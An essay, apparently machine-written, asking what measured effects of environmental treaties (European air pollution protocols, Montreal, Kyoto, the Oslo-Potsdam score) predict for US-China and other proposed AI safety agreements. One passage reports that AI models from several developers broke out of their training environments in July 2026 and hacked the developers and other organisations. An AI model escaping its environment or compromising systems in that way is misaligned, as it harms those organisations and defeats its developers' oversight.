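# What the measured effectiveness of environmental treaties predicts for international AI safety agreements

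## Environmental treaties and the AI agreements they are compared with

Environmental treaties are agreements between states to limit pollution or the use of a shared resource. Governments have concluded hundreds of them since the middle of the twentieth century, and for about three decades political scientists and economists have tried to measure whether the treaties changed what states do. Their findings are now being used to predict how well international agreements on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence would work. Governments and researchers have proposed such agreements, but no binding treaty limits the most capable AI systems, so predictions have to rest on the record of treaties about other things.

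How far the older evidence applies to AI depends on the mechanism behind each finding. If tanker owners obeyed a rule because a port inspector could check the ship's tanks, the finding applies to AI only where an inspector could check something comparable. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, unrestricted AI development carries a substantial probability of human extinction, which makes it comparable to nuclear and biological weapons, but restricting it may require states to forgo short-term economic gains, as environmental rules do. On that view, arms control is at least as close a comparison as environmental treaties. However, pollution can be measured in tonnes per country per year, which is a large part of why researchers have been able to estimate what environmental treaties achieved.

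### Shared harms and free riders

Sulphur from a power station in one country can fall as acid rain on the lakes of another. The polluting country would pay to clean the smoke, but much of the benefit would go abroad. When harm crosses borders like this, each government has too little reason to act alone.

Suppose four states share a lake, and each lets untreated sewage run into it. Treating its own sewage costs a state 3 million dollars a year and improves the lake by an amount worth 1 million to each of the four. A state acting alone would pay 3 million and get back 1 million, so none of them acts. If all four acted, each would pay 3 million and get back 4 million. If only three acted, they would break even, and the fourth would gain 3 million without paying anything.

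Economists call the clean lake a public good because no state can exclude another from it, and one state's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. A state free rides when it takes the benefit and leaves the cost to others. Each state does better by not contributing, even though all would gain if all contributed, whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *c* is the cost of one state's effort, *b* is what that effort is worth to each state, and *n* is the number of states.

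A treaty can make joining the better choice. If the four states agree that none has to treat its sewage until all have joined, a state that stays out gets nothing instead of 3 million. Once the treaty is in force, each member again has an incentive to cheat, because quietly stopping treatment saves it 3 million and loses it only 1 million, and there is no world government to punish it.

AI safety has some of this structure. A state that makes its developers test their systems for longer bears the delay itself, while the protection against a runaway system or an engineered pathogen extends to everyone. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, report that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules partly because, without collaboration, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. AI differs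 from the lake example in an important way, because a state that skips safety work may pull ahead of its rivals, whereas nobody gains an advantage over a neighbour by having the dirtier sewage works.

### How a treaty comes to bind

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies that states build around a problem, usually by treaty. Many environmental regimes begin with a convention that identifies the problem, commits the parties to research and regular meetings, and leaves the expensive duties for later protocols. Protocols are separate treaties under the convention that its members may join or decline. Lawyers call the original treaty a framework convention if negotiators planned both steps from the start. The best-known example is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which states adopted two of the treaties described below.

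By signing a treaty, a government mostly signals intent. The state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Domestic law often sets a condition for ratification. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve. Even after ratification, a state is bound only once the treaty enters into force. This commonly requires a set number of ratifications, and some treaties also require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of something, such as emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the emissions threshold could not be met without Russia, and the protocol did not enter into force until 2005.

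Governments can avoid the treaty-making procedure by issuing declarations, codes of conduct or standards. These instruments, known as soft law, are quick to produce but not legally binding.

### Five environmental regimes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified it, and the parties have tightened the phase-out schedules several times.

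European and North American states signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in 1979, mainly in response to acid rain. The convention itself contains few firm obligations. Later protocols added them, starting in 1985 with one that committed its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

Two of the treaties deal with greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries, which together came to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party announces its own target. Parties must submit new targets every five years and report on their progress, but they are not obliged to meet their targets.

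Tankers used to wash out their tanks and empty oily ballast water at sea, and the rules on oil pollution address this routine practice more than accidents. A 1954 convention restricted how much oil a ship could discharge and where. Its 1970s successor, MARPOL, added equipment requirements, such as separate ballast tanks on large new tankers.

These regimes differ widely in how much they changed, and researchers do not always agree even about a single one.

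### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Developers train them by using computers to adjust the models' internal numbers based on vast amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel in data centres.

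Most treaty proposals start from the number of operations used to train a model. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count and withhold them. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Its link with capability is an observed regularity rather than a law of nature, and as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Scholefield and colleagues note that proposals therefore require the threshold to be revised regularly, in one case at a yearly meeting of the parties and in another every couple of months.

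The proposals address risks from malicious use and malfunction. People may use AI to produce fake content, break into computer systems or build biological and chemical weapons. Systems may also be unreliable, or their developers may lose control of them. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Loss of control over AI became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they gave the US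 and Chinese governments a common subject to discuss.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may become. All other intergovernmental agreements on frontier AI are voluntary or still under discussion.

The most important talks are those between the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, US officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussion at that round of trade consultations as the first session of a dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on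 AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington days later, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results. Under the seventh item, the two sides would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet has much the same content but uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence".

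Progress since then is hard to gauge. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the November exchange had not yet taken place as of the 17th.

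Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any military decision involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

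The United States and China are competing as hard as before. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). These positions leave room for little more than a modest bilateral arrangement.

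Other initiatives have wider membership or firmer dates, but none has both and also includes the two leading AI states as parties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, and no foreign government takes part in it. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

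Six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). States have not yet started on a text.

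### What the treaty proposals contain

Researchers have proposed agreements that go much further than those governments have negotiated. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, end their review by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty". Development below a compute threshold would continue as before. Above it, public AI safety institutes would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that the model's development paused. The treaty is conditional because it would forbid nothing until an audit went badly. Cloud computing providers would report how much compute their customers use, and the parties would check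 on one another by overseeing the supply of chips. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

They leave the threshold itself to the institutes. Earlier drafts name figures. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ operations, the lowest in the literature, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times the lowest. Some drafts set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Disagreement this large reflects more than technical uncertainty. A treaty that starts at 10²¹ would cover models far below those the EU's law singles out, while one that starts at 10²⁵ would exempt nearly all developers.

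The other leading proposal is by Scher and colleagues (2025). As Finke describes it, the parties would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. One condition for ending the restrictions would be a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI, or making it pursue the goals its designers intend, work. Finke, who uses a cap of this kind as the starting point for studying how such agreements should end, points out that even a cap below present practice would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained within the limit. The cap would delay progress by an amount that depends on how fast data and algorithms improve.

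Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review expect rivalry between the main powers to put ratification out of reach for years, and would put the effort into standards bodies, summits and existing organisations instead of treaties. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement between Trump and Xi was "near impossible" and also unnecessary at this stage (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, ABC News, 2026). She thought it would be enough for both men to acknowledge that AI poses risks to their countries.

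### Alerts, tests and limits

The talks and the drafts between them contain three kinds of agreement, and they ask very different things of a state.

In an alert agreement, states notify each other of serious AI incidents. The US-China channel is the current example, though so far it is mostly an intention. Public statements leave unclear who would staff it or what should follow an alert. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so an existing line may still go unanswered. They also note that the plan does not include private companies. This is a serious gap, because the companies are likely to learn of an incident first. However, the channel would require little of either country. Lonergan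 (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that it would neither restrain innovation on either side nor shift the balance of AI power, and that it comes without enforcement or verification. Lonergan classes it with Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals tried to avoid accidental escalation.

A testing agreement goes further, because under it states require shared safety tests of frontier models and exchange the results. The audits in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty are the fullest version on paper, although that treaty also includes the power to order a pause. Allies have made a small start, and the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The United States and China so far have only a plan to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models,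 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Comparing methods is much easier than sharing results. The most thorough tests need access to a model's internal workings and staff with security clearance, so each country's institute may be able to run them only on models developed at home, and the other parties would have to trust its results. The tests are also immature, and Britain's institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe.

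Under a training limit, states cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The main example is Scher and colleagues' proposal, and no government is known to be negotiating such a limit. The burden would be heavy and would fall on the states whose membership matters most, because a cap holds back those that could otherwise exceed it. Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads on AI "wins". In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO sign, a few weaker states with some ability to build frontier AI stay outside, and American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

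## What it means for a treaty to be effective

If the United States and China adopted a training limit, their legislatures would pass laws and their regulators would write licensing rules. Developers might then train smaller models, and the risk of a catastrophe might fall. Researchers who study treaties call the rules and institutions "outputs", the changes in behaviour "outcomes", and the changes in the problem "impacts". Neither of the first two guarantees the next. Developers could evade the licensing rules, or obey them and still reach the same dangerous capabilities with better algorithms.

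In a data set of 37 cases cited in Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), half of the regimes changed behaviour, but only 35 per cent played a significant role in solving the problem. A treaty's effect on the environment is also harder to trace than its effect on behaviour. The ozone layer, for example, takes decades to heal after emissions stop, and much else changes in the meantime. Helm and Sprinz's *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) therefore measures emissions, which follow fairly directly from a treaty's rules and which scientists can link to the damage.

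### Compliance without effect

A state complies with a treaty when its behaviour matches the rules, whatever the reason, so it can comply fully with a treaty that has almost no effect on it, as Bulgaria did with two protocols on air pollution. Bulgaria cut its sulphur emissions by 31 per cent between 1980 and 1993, just over the 30 per cent that the European sulphur protocol required. But the experts whom Helm and Sprinz consulted thought Bulgaria would have cut them by 30 per cent without any regime. A later protocol required states to keep nitrogen oxide emissions at or below their 1987 level. Bulgaria's fell by 21 per cent, the same as the estimated fall without a regime.

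Spain, by contrast, did not sign the sulphur protocol, so it had no 30 per cent target to meet. It still cut its emissions by 38 per cent, compared with the estimated 23 per cent it would have cut without the wider air pollution regime. Counting compliant states would therefore treat Bulgaria as a success for the regime and overlook the regime's estimated effect on Spain. High compliance may also mean only that negotiators chose easy rules.

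### The Oslo-Potsdam score

The political scientist Arild Underdal proposed comparing a regime's actual performance with two benchmarks. Comparing it with the no-regime counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime, shows whether the regime mattered. The distance to the collective optimum, the outcome at which no party can gain more without another losing, shows how much of the problem remains. Helm and Sprinz combined both comparisons into one number, now known as the Oslo-Potsdam score.

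Let AP be actual performance, NR the no-regime counterfactual and CO the collective optimum. A perfect regime would move behaviour the whole distance from NR to CO, which is CO − NR. The real regime moved it AP − NR. Effectiveness, *E*, is the share of the distance covered:

*E* = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

A regime that changes nothing scores 0, and one that reaches the optimum scores 1. In the lake example, where no state treats its sewage on its own, a treaty that got three of the four states to do so would score 0.75.

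Now take a pollutant. Emissions would have been 100 without the treaty, they are 80 with it, and the optimum is 40. The treaty achieved a reduction of 20 out of a possible 60:

*E* = (80 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.33

If a second researcher puts the optimum at 70, the possible reduction shrinks to 30:

*E* = (80 − 100) / (70 − 100) = 0.67

The score has doubled even though emissions have not changed. It depends just as much on what emissions would have been without the treaty. If they would have fallen to 80 anyway, the score is zero, whatever the optimum is.

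Using the treaty's own target as the optimum would avoid the argument over where to put it, but Helm and Sprinz reject this because negotiators could then earn a perfect score by setting a target that asks for little. They calculate the optimum from states' costs instead. A government acting alone keeps cutting emissions until removing one more tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do at home. At the optimum, it goes on until the cost equals the damage the tonne would do in all countries together. Write *m*ᵢ for country *i*'s cost of removing one more tonne, *t*ᵢⱼ for the share of its emissions that lands in country *j*, and *d*ⱼ for the damage that a further tonne does there. Then:

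- without a regime, *m*ᵢ = *t*ᵢᵢ*d*ᵢ
- at the collective optimum, *m*ᵢ = Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ*d*ⱼ

Meteorologists had measured how pollution travels across Europe, and engineers had estimated the cost of reducing it, but nobody had reliable figures for the damage it caused. Helm and Sprinz therefore asked experts how far each country would have cut its emissions without the regime. From the cost of the last tonne removed at that level, they inferred how much damage the government must have assumed. The method is ingenious, but any error in the experts' estimate of those cuts also makes the calculated optimum wrong.

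### Scores for European air pollution

For sulphur dioxide, research teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and academia. A specialist who had followed the regime for many years answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's answers.

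They also had to assume how damage grows with pollution. Their main calculation assumes that each further tonne does more harm the more polluted a country already is. The alternative is to assume that every tonne does the same harm.

| Pollutant and period | Assumed harm per further tonne | Cut without the regime | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Rising | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
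| Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Constant | 41% | 49% | 76% | 0.24 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 | Rising | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 | Constant | 11% | 14% | 45% | 0.11 |

On these estimates, most of the fall in sulphur emissions would have happened without the regime. The regime added 8 percentage points to the cut, and at least another 13 would have been worthwhile. Helm and Sprinz think it is more realistic to assume that harm per tonne rises with pollution, because removing another tonne is worth less as neighbouring countries clean up. The choice of assumption nearly triples the score for nitrogen oxides. That score is also fragile because it depends on a difference of 3 percentage points between the actual change in emissions and one specialist's estimate of the change without the regime. Where enough comparable countries exist, researchers can estimate what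 would have happened without a treaty statistically instead of asking experts.

### Objections to the method

Oran Young, a leading scholar of international regimes and the method's main critic, objected that a baseline without any cooperation is a worst case, which makes regimes look more useful than they are. Games of this kind can also have several stable outcomes, in which case theory does not determine a single baseline. Population, economic growth and technology also affect pollution, whatever governments decide.

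Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), accept the point about several outcomes, but reply that no model in political science includes every cause and that Young offers no better one. They have a stronger answer on the worst case, which is that the published scores came from experts who knew how much states were already cooperating before the regime. They add that a biased baseline can still show whether a change of rules made a regime more or less effective, provided the bias is about the same before and after. This argument works well for comparing one regime over time but less well for ranking regimes that deal with different problems, because there is little reason to expect their baselines to be equally biased.

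Young also called the optimum "an essentially contested concept". An economist would weigh the costs of cleanup against its benefits, while an ecologist might look for the level of pollution that a lake can absorb. The score also covers only the problem a regime was built to solve, so a regime could score well even if its side effects made it harmful overall. Hovi and colleagues agree that the choice of optimum is a value judgement and say that the formula works with any of the candidates. It does work mathematically, but people who disagree about the optimum will still disagree about a regime's score.

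The exchange ended without agreement. *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (Young, 2003) concluded that the revised method had not solved the basic problems with either benchmark. *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) called the method imperfect but not fundamentally flawed, and pointed out that most rival methods can show only whether a regime made a difference, not whether it solved the problem. *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig, 2012) added that the score handles time poorly. The regime for North Pacific fur seals succeeded for years and then collapsed, so its score would depend heavily on the year it was calculated.

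The formula is most useful for identifying the unstated assumptions behind a claim that a treaty is effective. Anyone who makes that claim has assumed something about what would have happened without the treaty and what result would have been good enough.

### Well-run institutions and cleaner air

Governments often judge international bodies by how well they are run, which is much easier to observe than their effect on the environment. In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt tested whether better-run organisations also do more for the environment. He combined donor governments' ratings of the performance of six environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 into one index. The six included the UN Environment Programme and the fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol. He then compared the index with the concentration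 of fine particles in the air of the countries where the organisations ran programmes.

When the organisations working in a country performed better, its air tended to become slightly cleaner. From the worst performance to the best, the predicted concentration of fine particles fell from about 26.3 to 25.5 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 3 per cent. Böhmelt found this relationship within countries over time but no significant difference between countries. He controlled for factors including income, population and democracy, but acknowledges that his methods cannot fully establish causation. Fine particles are also an odd measure for some of these bodies, since the Montreal Protocol's fund pays for replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The study gives some reason to prefer a competent secretariat, but competence is very little evidence that the problem is shrinking.

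### How parties judge their own treaties

Many environmental treaties require their parties to evaluate them. In *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, Selin and Selin (2026) studied how the parties to seven treaties on ozone, persistent organic pollutants, mercury and climate change have done this. They distinguish four steps. States agree on objectives and ways to reach them (agreement), choose indicators to track progress (translation), assess whether the treaty caused the changes the indicators show (attribution), and use the findings to revise the treaty (reformulation).

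Much of the bargaining takes place in the second step, choosing indicators, even though it looks technical. In a lecture that the two researchers gave in Vienna in November 2025, Henrik Selin said that choosing indicators is all about "politics, politics, politics", according to Talkova's report. Their main example was the Stockholm Convention, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and travel long distances. Its parties began with 12 chemicals, known as the "dirty dozen", and have added 24 more. They have merged or adapted indicators between evaluations and had to work with patchy monitoring data. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Do international environmental treaties work*, the parties to the Minamata Convention on mercury are drawing on the Stockholm approach for their own first evaluation.

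Selin and Selin conclude that these evaluations are political processes through which parties learn and hold each other to account. The evaluations may not yield a credible estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, but they can lead directly to a change in it, because the parties that evaluate the treaty can also amend it.

### The score applied to AI agreements

An alert agreement is the easiest of the three test cases to score. Actual performance could be the number of serious incidents that the other government hears about in time to act. The counterfactual is the number it would hear about in time anyway, through company statements, journalists and spies. Suppose ten serious incidents occur in a year, and the other government would hear of four in time without the agreement and seven with it. The optimum is nine, because one incident involves a military system and reporting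 it would do more harm than good. The score is then (7 − 4) / (9 − 4), or 0.6. In practice, nobody could count the incidents that went unnoticed, and a rise in alerts could mean either more candour or more accidents.

For a testing agreement, one could count the frontier models that go through shared safety tests before release. The counterfactual is already fairly high, because developers test their own models and the British and American institutes have tested some jointly. A treaty that required only what companies do now would have full compliance and a score near zero, like the sulphur protocol in Bulgaria. The optimum might be for every frontier model to go through the tests, but that would be an optimum for behaviour only. Today's tests cannot show that a system is safe, so the danger could remain even at a score of 1.

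The optimum is most disputed for a limit on training. The parties could measure the size of the largest training runs, but the purpose of a cap is to gain time before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose superintelligent AI would arrive in 2030 without a treaty and in 2031 with one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposes delaying it until 2040. If 2040 is the optimum, the treaty scores 0.1. If the optimum were 2032, the same treaty would score 0.5. If any delay did more harm than good, CO would equal NR, and the treaty would have no score because the formula would require division by zero.

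Serious people hold very different positions on this range. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

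The collective optimum was easier to estimate in the air pollution studies than it would be for AI. Sprinz and Helm (1999), in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, observe that politicians argue much more about the damage from pollution than about the cost of reducing it, because engineers can estimate the cost. For AI, both the damage and the cost are disputed. Delay would postpone medical advances, and the damage it avoids depends on the probability of a catastrophe. The calculation also cannot account for Amodei's point about authoritarian states. A collective optimum adds up the gains and losses of every party, including China, so a lead that benefits one country at another's expense cancels out.

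Effectiveness scores are also harder to apply when the harm is irreversible. Removing half of the excess sulphur spares some of the lakes. But if losing control of an AI system would be permanent, a treaty that stopped nine out of ten dangerous training runs might score 0.9 and still fail, because the tenth run could cause that loss.

### Six weeks and three days

An output can differ greatly from its effect, as a decision by one company shows. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's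 median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to speed up its research. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of the research would arrive about two weeks later. The wait is a third as long as the first delay but would then have several times the effect, because it would recur with each new model and slow the research itself.

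All these figures are forecasts from a model built by a group that wants AI development to slow down. They also measure only time, so if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the forecast of two to three days would not include that gain.

### When a finding transfers to AI

Young warns against carelessly applying findings even from one environmental problem to another, since some of the most notable features of the ozone regime would not work for climate change. To test whether a finding transfers to AI, we need to identify the mechanism behind it, list the conditions that mechanism requires, and check whether each holds for the AI agreement in question. If a condition does not hold, the agreement may still succeed, but the environmental finding is no longer a reason to expect it to.

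The Stockholm Convention's list of chemicals has grown through repeated review, in which parties look at the evidence and then amend the treaty. This process needs indicators that the parties accept, enough monitoring data, a meeting with the power to make amendments, and a problem that changes slowly enough for the reviews to keep up. An AI testing agreement could have the indicators and the meeting if its drafters wrote them in, but the data would have to come largely from companies, which have reasons to withhold some of it. Speed is the hardest condition to meet. The Stockholm parties have amended their convention nine times in about 15 years, or once every 20 months on average, while AI developers release new frontier models every few months. The Stockholm experience therefore supports a testing agreement only if its parties can revise the tests much faster than the Stockholm parties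 have ever revised the list of chemicals.

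## Measured effects of individual treaties

Helm and Sprinz asked experts how far sulphur emissions would have fallen without the European air pollution regime. Economists have tried to answer the same question using data from countries that did not join its protocols. For one protocol, their estimates range from no effect to a cut of more than a fifth, and much of the difference comes from how each researcher made the comparison.

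### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

States choose which treaties to join, and a government that is already closing its coal plants gives up little by promising to cut sulphur. Members' emissions may therefore fall faster than other countries' even if the treaty has no effect. Economists call this problem self-selection. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys the research on why states join treaties.

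Treaties can also change what non-members do. In 1995 Iceland, which had not joined the European protocol on nitrogen oxides, began requiring catalytic converters in new cars, shortly after the European Union did. If non-members clean up because members did, comparing the two groups understates the treaty's effect. The comparison overstates the effect if polluting factories move from members to non-members. A researcher can avoid some of these spillovers by leaving out the members' neighbours, but those are usually the countries most similar to the members.

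Timing also complicates measurement. States adopted the sulphur protocol in 1985 and it entered into force in 1987, but it measured their cuts from 1980 levels. A government that expected this baseline had a reason to start cutting early. A study that starts counting in 1987 treats those early cuts as predating the treaty.

### Difference-in-differences

The most common method compares changes instead of levels. Say that members' average emissions fell from 100 before a treaty to 70 after it, while non-members' fell from 80 to 70. Members cut by 30 and non-members by 10, so the method credits the treaty with the remaining 20:

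effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, such as members being richer, and shocks that hit both alike, such as a rise in the oil price. The result is the treaty's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and self-selection is the main reason it might fail. In this example, if members would have cut by 25 without the treaty, its effect was 5, not 20.

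Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, applied the method to the 1988 Sofia Protocol, which required states to hold nitrogen oxide emissions at their 1987 level. They compared 18 European countries that had ratified by 1994 with seven that had not. All 25 belonged to the 1979 convention on air pollution, so the seven could have joined the protocol but had declined. They estimated that members' emissions fell about 2.4 per cent a year faster than they would have without the protocol. In the version published in 2005, the estimate was 2.1 per cent.

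### Synthetic controls

A newer method builds a separate comparison for each member. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) applies it to three protocols to the 1979 convention, using emissions data for countries worldwide from 1970 to 2008. The paper's estimate for France under the sulphur protocol shows how the method works.

She set France's sulphur emissions per head in 1979 to 100. A computer then searched for a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol that resembled France before 1980, mainly in the path and level of its emissions, with some weight on income and dependence on fossil fuels. The weights, *w*ⱼ, add up to 1. This mix is the synthetic France, and its emissions after 1980 stand in for what the real France would have emitted without the treaty. If *Y* stands for emissions, the estimated effect in year *t* is:

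effect in year *t* = *Y*(France, *t*) − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Y*(*j*, *t*)

France's emissions from 1980 to 1994 averaged 29 points below those of its synthetic version. To test whether chance could explain this, Isaksen repeated the calculation for each country outside the treaty as if it had joined. France had the fifth-largest drop in the group of 42. A country with no treaty effect would rank that high about 12 per cent of the time, so France's result alone is weak evidence that the treaty reduced emissions.

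The evidence for an effect comes from the average rank of all 12 members. If the protocol had done nothing, that average would have been about 50 per cent. It was 29 per cent, and the probability of so low an average by chance is below 1 per cent. This calculation treats the members' ranks as independent, although neighbouring countries share weather, fuel markets and policies. When Isaksen allowed for this, the sulphur result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the results for the other two protocols remained significant.

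### The dispute over Europe's air pollution protocols

*Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) studied 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. It found no significant effect from the sulphur protocol, known as the Helsinki Protocol, or from the Oslo Protocol that replaced it in 1994. Two earlier studies with smaller samples also found no significant effect from Helsinki.

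Isaksen found large effects for the Helsinki and Sofia protocols and for the 1991 Geneva Protocol, which covers volatile organic compounds. These are vapours from fuel, paint and solvents that help to form smog. The table shows the gap in emissions between members and their synthetic controls, as a percentage of members' emissions just before the start date.

| Protocol | Pollutant | Start date used | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Average gap (95% interval) |
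|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Sulphur dioxide | 1980 | 23 | 22 | 18 (6–24) |
| Sofia | Nitrogen oxides | 1987 | 11 | 18 | 13 (6–20) |
| Geneva | Volatile organic compounds | 1990 | 15 | 20 | 13 (6–20) |

By 1993 the members of the Helsinki Protocol had cut sulphur emissions by 49 per cent, though they had promised only 30 per cent. Emissions in their synthetic controls had fallen by 27 per cent, so Isaksen attributes the other 22 points to the protocol. Helm and Sprinz had reported the same 49 per cent cut, but their experts thought 41 per cent would have happened anyway. Replacing the experts' estimate with Isaksen's, while keeping Helm and Sprinz's optimum of 62 per cent, would raise the regime's score from 0.39 to 0.63. The two studies cover different countries, and Helm and Sprinz derived the optimum partly from the experts' estimate, so 0.63 only roughly indicates how much the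 score depends on the counterfactual.

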